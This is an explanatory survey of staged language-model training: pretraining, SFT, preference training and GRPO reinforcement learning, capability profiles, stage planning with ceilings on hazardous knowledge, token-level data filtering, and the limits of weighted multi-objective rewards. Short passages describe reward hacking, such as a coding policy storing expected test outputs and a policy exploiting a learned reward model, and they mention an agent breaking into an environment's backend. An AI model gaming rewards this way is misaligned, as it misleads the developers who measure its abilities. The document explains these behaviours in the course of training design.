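# Staged training and weighted multi-objective rewards for shaping model capability profiles

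## How language models are trained in stages and what a reward does

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), given the text so far. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to make some continuations more likely and others less likely. Developers usually divide training into stages, each with its own data, objective and finishing condition, and save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. In the later stages they also use rewards, which are numerical scores for whole responses, and training shifts the model toward responses that score well. A developer who wants several qualities, such as correctness, safety and variety, can score each one separately, multiply each score, called a reward term, by a weight, and add the results to get a weighted sum.

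Most detailed public accounts of this work describe open models, which are smaller than the leading commercial ones. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from Amazon, that even teams who release their models tend to describe the later stages in little detail.

### From raw text to checkable answers

Pretraining comes first and takes the longest. The developer runs a very large body of text through the model, and each update raises the probability of the token that came next. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that this objective counts every token equally, whatever its quality or later use. This means nobody has to label or score the text, so pretraining scales well. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow a user's instructions.

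Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and checkpoints for every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, so the family is a convenient worked example. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the version with 32 billion parameters, pretraining and the two shorter stages that directly follow it took about 47 of the project's 56 days of computing.

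Midtraining continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens aimed at code, mathematics and general knowledge, including some instructions and worked reasoning to prepare for later stages. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, extended the length of text the model can handle. Midtraining changes the data more than the method. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents a run on the older OLMo 2 model in which midtraining starts from a pretraining checkpoint and keeps the next-token objective. Trade-offs already appear at this stage. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports choosing smaller update steps when midtraining its 30-billion-parameter model, to balance gains on new synthetic data against an acceptable loss on ordinary text.

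Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example requests paired with good responses. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model used about 2.3 million such pairs. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only the response tokens contribute to the updates. In the Rufus-Air mix, 27 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens contributed.

Practitioners describe the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages, presents it as a way to put answers in the right form. Chang and colleagues call it a capability-building stage. Their SFT checkpoint scored 90.8 on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, against 84.2 for the vendor's finished version of the same base model. The two descriptions probably apply to different amounts of data. Rufus-Air used nine million examples, many of them generated by other strong models,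 whereas the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short SFT phase that mainly teaches response formats and the syntax for using tools.

Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or a judge model marks one response to a prompt as better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to those comparisons, so that its score predicts which response people would prefer, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that production teams seldom do this in a single pass, because they keep renewing the preference data and the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on stored pairs, raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one.

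In DPO, the contrast between the two responses in a pair can matter more than the quality of the better one. Ettinger and colleagues found that more SFT on good responses from a 32-billion-parameter model lowered a development checkpoint's average over ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5. When they paired the same responses with poor ones from a model about one-fiftieth the size and applied DPO, the average rose to 72.9.

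The Olmo 3 sequence ends with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to roughly 105,000 prompts and receives a reward for each response. Programs check the responses in mathematics, code and instruction-following. For mathematics, a verifier gives 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs test cases. For instruction-following, it gives 1 only if the response meets every constraint in the prompt. Open-ended chat has no such check, so another language model gives a score between 0 and 1. The results of this stage depend a good deal on the earlier ones because, as *What Broke & Why* stresses, reinforcement learning reshapes attempts that a model already makes and cannot reinforce an attempt that never occurs.

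Developers vary this sequence. Chang and colleagues run RLHF last, after six intervening stages for reasoning, coding, instruction-following and tool use. According to *What Broke & Why*, projects built on checkable rewards often omit preference training. Between SFT and reinforcement learning, the Muse Glimmer team added a round of distillation in which the small model writes responses and a larger one supplies target probabilities for each token. Beam's developers train one expert for tool-using tasks and another for alignment, then merge them by distillation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method with twelve experts.

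### Capability profiles

A single average score hides much of what these stages do. A capability profile lists a model's scores across many abilities and behaviours. The two models below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 55 |
| Coding | 80 | 65 |
| Following instructions | 60 | 75 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 50 | 85 |
| Average | 70 | 70 |

Someone choosing a model for a public help desk would not treat A and B as equivalent. Real models differ in similar ways. Muse Glimmer scores 75.5 on MCPAtlas, a test of tool use, while Qwen3.6-27B, a rival of similar size, scores 62.5. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, Muse Glimmer scores 65.9 and Qwen3.6-27B scores 75.6.

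A model's capability profile also changes from stage to stage. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, DPO raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 67.8 to 75.1, but lowered the score on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows exact instructions, from 77.9 to 75.9. Reinforcement learning then raised IFEval to 88.2 and barely changed LiveCodeBench, which ended at 75.2. The score on GPQA, a test of science questions, rose from 45.8 to 48.6 after DPO and fell to 46.2 after reinforcement learning. Each score is the mean of only three runs, so the large rise in IFEval is more reliable than the small changes in GPQA.

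### One reinforcement learning update

In reinforcement learning the usual name for the model is the policy: a rule that gives each possible response a probability. A widely used method for updating it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The procedure for one prompt is short. The policy writes several responses, a verifier or reward model scores each one, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for a group of $G$ responses, the advantage of response $i$ is

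$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage means that the response beat the group's average, and the update raises its probability. A negative one lowers it.

For example, a model might give four responses to a mathematics problem, of which only the first is right. If a right response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

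| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

When only the final answer is scored, every token in the response receives the same advantage. A correct step in a wrong solution is therefore penalized as much as the mistake that made the answer wrong.

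The same reward can produce very different updates, because a response's advantage also depends on the rewards of the other responses in its group. If three of the four responses had been right, each correct one would have received an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the rewards would have contributed nothing to the update. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens when prompts are too easy or too hard, and also when a policy's responses have become too similar. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the result also depends on the convention used for the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four when computing the variance in the example would change +1.73 to +1.5.

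Some developers skip the division. Ettinger and colleagues only subtract the mean, because dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages on questions that nearly all responses get right or nearly all get wrong. The effect is large in big groups. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, and if only one of them is right, its advantage is about 7.9 with the division and 0.98 without it. When the reward is a sum of several terms, the division also changes how much each term counts.

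GRPO limits the size of each update by clipping. Once a token's probability has moved a set proportion away from its value when the policy wrote the response, pushing it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. Clipping comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that gets its baseline from a second trained network, typically about as large as the policy, whereas GRPO uses a group average. The original GRPO also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of an earlier checkpoint, the reference model.

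### Several aims in one reward

A single reward ranks models by score, but with several rewards, two models can each be better than the other at something. Suppose a developer trains three versions of a model and measures mathematics and safe refusal. Version P scores 80 and 60, version Q scores 70 and 75, and version R scores 65 and 70. Q beats R on both measures, so there is no reason to keep R. P is better than Q at mathematics but worse at safe refusal, so the scores alone don't determine which to choose. P and Q form the Pareto front of this small set, meaning the outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Choosing between them requires judging how much each objective matters, and weights are one way to express that judgement.

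A model can also score well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. If a coding reward is the share of test cases that a program passes, a program that stores the expected outputs gets full marks without solving the problem. Learned reward models have a similar weakness. In a 2022 Anthropic study that Wang and colleagues summarize, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, built a reward model from each half and trained policies against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward, where the model used for training scored the policy too highly. Larger reward models were considerably more robust.

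Three kinds of reward term are common in attempts to shape a model's capability profile, usually alongside a score for correctness. An alignment term scores whether the model behaves as the developer intends, for example by being honest or refusing dangerous requests. A stability term discourages large changes from a reference. The KL penalty is the usual example, and a reward for agreeing with the majority answer among several responses is another. A novelty term rewards responses that differ from other responses or from the policy's earlier behaviour.

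Reward terms within one family can conflict. In the Anthropic study, a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. A single model trained on both kinds of comparison could judge both.

Engineers use "stability" to mean two different things. The first is that a training run does not collapse. As a policy improves, for example, more of its groups of responses contain identical rewards and drop out, so each update relies on fewer useful responses. Ettinger and colleagues sample fresh prompts until the batch is full again, and they report much steadier training as a result. The second meaning is that the model's behaviour stays close to a reference, which is the kind of stability a KL penalty promotes.

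Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty from their reinforcement learning and saw neither a destabilized run nor over-optimization of the reward, although nothing else in the objective held the policy near its starting point. Clipping limits change relative to the policy that generated the latest responses. That policy is itself updated during training, so many small permitted steps can add up to a large change from the starting point. In standard RLHF, by contrast, the KL penalty uses a reference model that stays frozen after SFT. The penalty only discourages movement away from whichever reference the developer picks, and an iterative variant in *DeepSeekMath* resets that reference to the current policy at the start of each round.

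No standard recipe combines exactly an alignment term, a stability term and a novelty term. The *DeepSeekMath* objective has a reward model for mathematics and a KL penalty, but no novelty term. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses verifiers and a judge model, with neither a KL penalty nor a novelty term. Muse Glimmer's final stage explicitly combines several objectives, but these are reward models, verifiers and task success, plus a length penalty that varies with the reasoning effort the user selects. Evidence about combining all three kinds of term therefore has to come largely from experiments on one or two of them at a time.

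## Planning the stages and their intermediate targets

To plan staged training, a developer tests the current checkpoint and lists the gaps between its capability profile and the one its successor should have. The developer sets a lowest acceptable score (a floor) for each wanted ability and a highest acceptable score (a ceiling) for each hazardous ability or unwanted habit. The developer then assigns each gap to the training stage that can close it. This gives every stage an intermediate target, meaning the part of the profile it should reach and the limits it must not cross.

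*ACLArena* (2026) studies agents trained in successive stages. In its notation, stage $k$ starts from the policy $\pi_{k-1}$, trains it on prompts from a distribution $D_k$ with a reward $r_k$, and produces $\pi_k$. Planning means choosing every $D_k$ and $r_k$ in advance, even though the policies that later stages will start from do not exist yet.

### A worked plan

Suppose a developer wants to replace a general assistant. All the figures in this example are invented, and the scores are percentages.

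| Measure | Current model | Wanted in the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62 | at least 75 |
| Coding | 58 | at least 70 |
| Following exact instructions | 72 | at least 85 |
| General chemistry | 64 | at least 60 |
| Unsafe requests refused | 65 | at least 90 |
| Harmless requests refused | 3 | at most 5 |
| Hazardous chemistry (guessing scores 25) | 48 | at most 30 |

The gap in hazardous chemistry calls for a new pretraining run, because the model learned that material from its pretraining text and later training tends to hide such knowledge without removing it. SFT examples can teach the form of a precise answer. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and coding, because programs can check the answers and the current model already solves some of the problems. Judging whether a refusal was appropriate takes a learned reward model, so the developer puts the refusal training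 stage last and keeps it short to limit reward hacking.

| Stage | Data | Reward terms and weights | Target | Ceiling | Finishing condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining | General text and code, with hazardous chemistry filtered out | None (next-token prediction) | General chemistry 60 | Hazardous chemistry 30 | Token budget spent |
| 2. SFT | 1 million requests with good responses, including refusals | None (next-token prediction) | Exact instructions 75, mathematics 60, coding 55 | Hazardous chemistry 30, harmless requests refused 5 | Loss on held-out examples stops falling |
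| 3. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 50,000 problems that the stage 2 checkpoint solves sometimes but not always | Correctness 1, KL penalty 0.01 | Mathematics 78, coding 73, exact instructions 88 | As in stage 2 | Targets met at two successive tests, or 2,000 updates |
| 4. RLHF | 30,000 open-ended and unsafe requests | Helpfulness 0.5, safe behaviour 0.5, KL penalty 0.05 | Unsafe requests refused 90, all other floors still met | As in stage 2 | Targets met at two successive tests, or 500 updates |

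The stage 3 targets are three points above the final floors to leave room for some loss during stage 4. For example, Chang and colleagues' Rufus-Air model fell from 67.8 to 65.6 over two stages on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The chemistry ceiling applies throughout because the model could relearn from later data what the filter removed. A stage that cannot reach its target ends when it hits its cap on updates. A stage gate, a rule fixed beforehand, then determines whether training advances, continues, returns to an earlier checkpoint or stops.

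Developers sometimes assign individual questions to phases in the same way. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two Nvidia models, describes a set of questions about company filings that teacher models solved again. The developers assigned each question to SFT or reinforcement learning according to its measured difficulty.

### Ceilings on hazardous abilities

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. Aligned behaviour depends on context. An answer that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and people seeking harmful answers exploit this by presenting their requests as educational. The paper defines capability control as setting limits that hold in every context and against deliberate attempts to get round them, such as a limit on detailed guidance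 for making a human pathogen more lethal. For planning, the distinction implies that a hazardous ability needs its own limit, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain in helpfulness could outweigh the penalty for a dangerous answer.

A developer can enforce such a limit in the training data, in the model's parameters, or through filters around the deployed system. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend using all three because each fails in a different way. Training on demonstrations or preferences mostly suppresses an ability, and skilled users can restore it. Filtering the data could remove the ability, but they argue that this requires finding nearly all the relevant material, and a model might still infer harmful information from harmless text.

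They also conjecture that most of the performance models lose in alignment training comes from capability control, not alignment itself. As evidence, they cite models' frequent refusals of harmless requests, which they attribute to safety guardrails. This evidence is thin, and as they acknowledge, current pipelines train for both goals at once, which makes the source of the loss hard to isolate.

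Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested removing a capability during pretraining. Because their models (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters) were too small to show truly dangerous abilities, they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology and everything else.

Their filter works on single tokens because an otherwise harmless document can contain a few medical phrases. To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that can be described separately, and selected 600 features related to medicine. They labeled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole pretraining corpus. One version of the filter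 leaves medical tokens in the input but does not train the model to predict them. The other, called removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder.

The effect grew with model size. An unfiltered model could have matched the error on medical text of the largest model trained with token removal using about one seven-thousandth of the compute. For the largest model trained with whole documents filtered out, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. On open-ended health questions, the paper reports a tenfold drop in correct answers in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another.

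As a side effect, token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the field closest to medicine, but left other subjects unchanged. This is why the worked plan sets a floor for general chemistry. After refusal training, the models trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, even though they had never studied medicine, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that these models only have to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. The same models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse one and answer the other.

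The filter was also hard to undo. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical text, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to match the unfiltered model as a model treated with RMU did. RMU is a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

These results weaken the claim that filtering needs near-perfect identification. The best token classifier differed from the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and filtering with it still had a strong effect. But when Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, though it somewhat reduces performance on everything else. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from text that a user supplies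 in the prompt.

### Finding gaps in failed runs

A low score shows a gap but rarely which skill is missing. An agent that fails half its customer-service tasks might be misreading records, skipping steps or calling tools incorrectly, and each fault needs different training data. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) automated this diagnosis.

A language model first reads an agent's successful and failed runs and draws up a fixed list of candidate capabilities. It then labels every run for every capability: the task did not need it, the agent showed it, or the agent lacked it. For capability $c$, let $\mathrm{ER}^-(c)$ be the share of failed runs in which the agent lacked $c$, counting only runs that needed it, and let $\mathrm{ER}^+(c)$ be the same share among successful runs. The gap is

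$$\Delta(c) = \mathrm{ER}^-(c) - \mathrm{ER}^+(c).$$

TRACE keeps a capability if the agent lacked it in at least 10% of all failed runs and if, among runs that needed it, the error rate is at least 20 percentage points higher in failures than in successes. Suppose 120 of 200 failed runs required the agent to check a condition before acting, and it neglected to do so in 72 of them. Among the successful runs, 50 required the check and the agent neglected it in 10. The error rates are 60% and 20%, a gap of 40 points, and the missing check appears in 36% of all failures, so TRACE would train this capability. Comparing failures with successes filters out faults that are common but do little harm.

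A second language model writes a training environment for each retained capability. Success in each environment depends mainly on that capability, and a program can check the result. Kang and colleagues then use GRPO to train a separate adapter, a small set of added parameters, in each environment while the original model stays frozen. A final training step trains the system to choose which adapter to use for each token.

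The tests ran two of Alibaba's Qwen models on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, and on SWE-bench Verified. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Method | τ²-Bench, Qwen3-30B | τ²-Bench, Qwen3.6-27B | SWE-bench, Qwen3-30B | SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.9 | 50.0 | 26.0 | 68.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without the diagnosis | 37.8 | 53.7 | 32.6 | 70.4 |
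| Diagnosed capabilities described in the prompt | 39.6 | 53.0 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
| One diagnosed capability trained | 40.3 | 55.4 | 36.6 | 71.0 |
| TRACE, all diagnosed capabilities trained | 48.2 | 59.1 | 41.0 | 73.2 |

In the third row, the model gets the same diagnosis without the training, which makes it a useful control. The gap between that row and the last suggests that the training matters as well as the diagnosis. The diagnosis was also fairly repeatable. In ten independent analyses of the customer-service runs, three of the four trained capabilities appeared every time and the fourth appeared eight times. The gains shrink on the stronger model, from 15 points to 5 on SWE-bench Verified. The customer-service test has only 164 tasks, so the 8.6-point lead over prompting with the smaller model amounts to 14 tasks.

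The method's diagnosis applies more directly to a staged plan than its training does, because the method trains separate adapters on a frozen model. These adapters cannot overwrite one another, but successive stages update the same parameters and so can undo earlier learning. The method finds only what causes failures in the chosen environment, so it can suggest floors but cannot help identify hazardous abilities that need a ceiling.

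### Two published pipelines

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a plan that grew out of measured faults. The Chinese company DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with rules that scored accuracy and format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, the developers used four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
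2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with rule-based rewards for accuracy, format and keeping to one language.
3. Another round of SFT on about 800,000 examples. These combined the best of the model's own responses with material unrelated to reasoning, such as writing.
4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request, which added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

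The first stage and the language reward in the second both address faults seen in R1-Zero. According to Wang and colleagues, preference rewards came late because they were feasible only once the earlier stages had made the reasoning solid. According to *What Broke & Why*, Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models with the same alternation of imitation and reinforcement under different names.

Rufus-Air is a more recent and more fully documented case. Chang and colleagues trained an open base model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages. They measured each of the seven stages after SFT against the checkpoint it started from, and the table shows one targeted test for each.

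| Stage | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA (science questions) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction-following | IFBench (exact instructions) | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| General agent | τ²-Bench, retail tasks | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | BrowseComp (web research) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
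| RLHF | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

The reasoning and coding stages use verifiable rewards. A language model scores instruction-following against written criteria, rule-based checks score the general agent, and execution tests score the coding agent. RLHF uses a judge's preferences. Chang and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model could exploit each reward, and they state that this order does not protect gains from earlier stages.

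Such a table is not a full capability profile, because for most stages it includes only the tests the stage was meant to improve. The reasoning stage also lowered the AIME 2025 mathematics score from 90.8 to 88.0. That drop is less than one question on a 30-question exam and may be noise, but it would have gone unrecorded if the plan had listed only the science target.

Three decisions about data in Rufus-Air apply to any staged plan. For reinforcement learning, Chang and colleagues dropped prompts that the policy already solved and, in most stages, those it never solved. The choice of prompts therefore depends on the checkpoint, and a developer cannot finish it until the previous stage ends. They also counted the SFT mix in both examples and tokens. General agent tasks made up 40% of the examples but 14% of the tokens that contributed to training, while mathematics made up 13% of the examples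 and 29% of the tokens. Finally, they searched the training data for questions from their own tests and removed 4,187 examples, since a target score means little if the model has already trained on the questions.

For explicit reward values, a better source is *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), which reports five separate runs on an Nvidia model. In the tool-use run, the basic reward is the share $c$ of required criteria that the response meets, minus a term for forbidden content. If the agent causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward becomes

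$$R = 0.25c - 0.25.$$

An agent that meets every criterion but causes such a side effect therefore gets 0 instead of 1. An attempt to break into the environment's backend gets −0.25 whatever else the agent achieves. A violation thus caps the reward at 0, whereas in a plain weighted sum, good work could offset a fixed penalty. The run on following constraints uses a milder penalty. A response that scores no better than its group's average loses up to 0.25 once it exceeds 32,768 tokens.

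Some developers combine or order these goals differently. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports applying SFT after reinforcement learning for three of its six models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on nearly all checkable tasks together, with a separate stage for software engineering largely because those runs are slow and would hold up the rest. A stage boundary can therefore reflect how long the training takes as much as any theory of how abilities build on one another. The model's successor, Nemotron 3.5 Super, combines checkable and preference rewards in one stage, sending each response to the appropriate scorer. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable than the company's earlier staged approach.

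### How well scores predict the next stage

All these plans assume that a checkpoint's scores are a good guide to how it will respond to further training, but two checkpoints with identical scores might respond differently. Suppose the same training would raise one by 6 points and the other by 2. A forecast based only on their scores must be the same for both, so it will be wrong by at least 2 points for one of them. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) proves the general version of this argument and then measures how much it matters.

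Researchers made 135 checkpoints from five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. From each checkpoint they branched four training runs, which they call micro-interventions, on artificial tasks such as rewriting symbols and adding up tables. Each run lasted eight updates and used 32 examples. They measured how each run changed the model's ability to predict the correct text in five areas: mathematics, code, science, reading and general text. They then described each checkpoint by its five current scores and the 20 changes.

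Liu and colleagues tried to predict how the checkpoint would respond to eight updates on real mathematics, code, science or reading data. They built two predictors from the short runs. One fitted a free statistical relation between the 20 changes and the response, and the other assumed that each kind of real training acts like a fixed mixture of the four short runs. They fitted the predictors on some model families and tested them on another. For two families, GLM and Granite, they fixed every prediction before running the training that would test it. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which is comparable only within a column.

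| Basis of the prediction | Three development families | GLM | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current scores | 9.987 | 1.339 | 1.172 |
| Average response in other families | 7.895 | not tested | not tested |
| Responses of matching checkpoints in other families | 7.913 | 0.939 | 0.692 |
| Short runs, free relation | 7.772 | 0.712 | 0.544 |
| Short runs, fixed mixture | 7.777 | 0.624 | 0.634 |

Current scores were the worst predictor in every column. In the development families, they did worse than guessing the average response seen elsewhere, regardless of checkpoint. The study's headline 39.4% reduction in squared error for those families is the short runs' improvement over current scores. Their improvement over the plain average is about 3%. The two sealed families provide better evidence that the short runs add information, because the free relation's squared error was about 40% lower than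 the matching-checkpoint prediction's in both.

The test is also harder than the one most developers face, because a predictor fitted on some families has to work on a new one. That change of family may partly explain why current scores fail. A developer who has trained several versions of the same model could fit a predictor to those versions. Still, Chang and colleagues saw a similar dependence within a single, much larger model, where instruction-following training produced larger gains when it started from the reasoning checkpoint than from the SFT checkpoint.

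The short runs helped less with choosing what to train on next. On GLM, predictions that combined current scores with the short runs picked the best of the four kinds of training 39.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for current scores alone. On Granite, the figures were 63.6% and 53.1%. When GLM trained on science data, the fixed-mixture predictor also got the direction of change wrong in every clear case, and four repeat runs confirmed that this was not chance.

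The training that the method requires also limits its usefulness. The four short runs take 32 updates in total, as many as trying all four kinds of real training for eight updates each. They save training only when a developer has more than four options to compare, or when the real options are much longer. A real stage may run for hundreds or thousands of updates, but the study has little evidence about longer training. In a smaller test on GLM, predictions that used both kinds of information reduced error relative to current scores by 45% at four updates, 37% at eight and 25% at sixteen.

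In the worked plan, the stage 3 mathematics target of 78 is therefore provisional. Before committing to it, the developer could run a short trial of the actual stage 3 training from the finished stage 2 checkpoint, test the whole profile, and adjust the data or the target if the scores don't change as the plan assumed.

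## What a fixed-weight sum of rewards can and cannot express

Stage 4 of the worked plan scores helpfulness and safe behaviour separately and gives each a weight of 0.5. With $n$ reward terms $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and a weight for each, the total reward is

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n.$$

Penalties, such as the KL penalty, are subtracted from the sum. Fixed weights stay the same throughout a stage, though other methods adjust the weights during training. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to decision-making under uncertainty, describes weighted sums as by far the most popular way to combine objectives in that field. They are convenient because they produce a single number, so a developer can use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged.

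### Weights as exchange rates

If alignment has a weight of 0.6 and novelty a weight of 0.2, one unit of alignment is worth three units of novelty, so a response that loses 0.1 in alignment gets a higher total only if it gains more than 0.3 in novelty. Only the ratio matters, since weights of 6 and 2 would rank every pair of responses the same way. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, therefore treat a set of $n$ weights as a direction without a length, which leaves $n-1$ numbers to choose. The KL penalty counts as one of the weighted terms, so multiplying the two reward weights by ten while leaving the penalty's weight at 0.05 makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to the rewards.

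An exchange rate between two reward terms is meaningful only when the units of both are fixed. In this invented example, the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.2, but the last column multiplies the novelty scores by ten.

| | Alignment (0 to 1) | Novelty (0 to 1) | Total | Total with novelty from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| Response Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 1.62 |

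X scores higher on the first scale and Y on the second. A developer who switched to the longer scale would have to cut the novelty weight to 0.02 to keep the original ranking.

Units are harder to set when a developer learns the reward terms from human comparisons. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study comparisons in which people may also answer that two behaviours are incomparable, because each is better in some respect. They prove that, under their model of how people answer, such comparisons determine the sum of the scores on the objectives but not how far apart those scores are. A behaviour whose true scores on two objectives are 1 and 0 might score 0.75 and 0.25 in the learned reward. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the learned scores would then have the same effect as weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the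 true ones.

Overlapping terms also distort the rate. If a developer rewards honesty at 0.3 and the absence of false claims at 0.3, an accurate answer earns both, so the effective weight on accuracy is closer to 0.6. Shi and Knox reduce this overlap by mapping which measures cause which others, then keeping a set of causes that takes few resources to measure and accounts for the rest.

In a weighted sum, a given change in a score also has the same effect at every level, so losing 0.1 in alignment lowers the reward for a barely acceptable response as much as for a nearly perfect one. Gains on other scores can offset such losses, which is why the worked plan gave hazardous chemistry its own ceiling. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes a similar case for law and privacy. If every score has an upper limit, a developer could instead keep safety in the sum with a very large weight, but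 then even trivial differences in safety would outweigh everything else.

### A compromise that no weights select

Some reasonable outcomes are never the best under any weights. Suppose a developer can choose among three policies with these scores:

| Policy | Alignment | Novelty | Total, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
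| B | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Neither A nor B dominates C, because A scores lower than C on novelty and B scores lower than C on alignment. All three are on the Pareto front of this set, and many developers would choose C. But if $w$ is the weight on alignment and $1-w$ the weight on novelty, the totals are $w$ for A, $1-w$ for B and 0.45 for C. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so A or B always has a higher total than C.

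If C scored 0.6 on both objectives, its total would be 0.6 whatever the weights. A would beat it only when $w$ was above 0.6, and B only when $w$ was below 0.4, so C would have the highest total at any weight in between.

A graph with alignment on one axis and novelty on the other shows the difference. For given weights, points with the same total lie on a straight line. Maximizing the total means moving that line outward, without turning it, until it touches the last available policy. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses the same picture for language models, with a flat surface in place of the line when there are more than two objectives. The last policy touched can be C when C is at (0.6, 0.6), because it then lies outside the segment between A and B. At (0.45, 0.45), C lies inside that segment, so it is never the last policy the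 line touches, whatever the line's slope.

If all the weights are positive, the policy with the highest total is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that at least matched it on every objective and beat it on one would have a higher total. The weights must be positive because a zero weight on novelty would tie (1, 0) with (1, 0.5), although the second is better. Varying the weights recovers the convex part of the front, where it bulges outward, but can miss policies in the dents. Both results apply to the policy that maximizes the total, and a real training run usually stops short of it.

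### Choosing between policies at random

The example no longer holds if a developer can choose between policies at random. If a coin toss decides whether A or B answers each request, the average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both objectives, so C is no longer on the Pareto front. Changing the odds gives every point on the line between A and B. The same method works for any two policies, so once random choice is allowed, the achievable average scores form a convex set, which has no dents.

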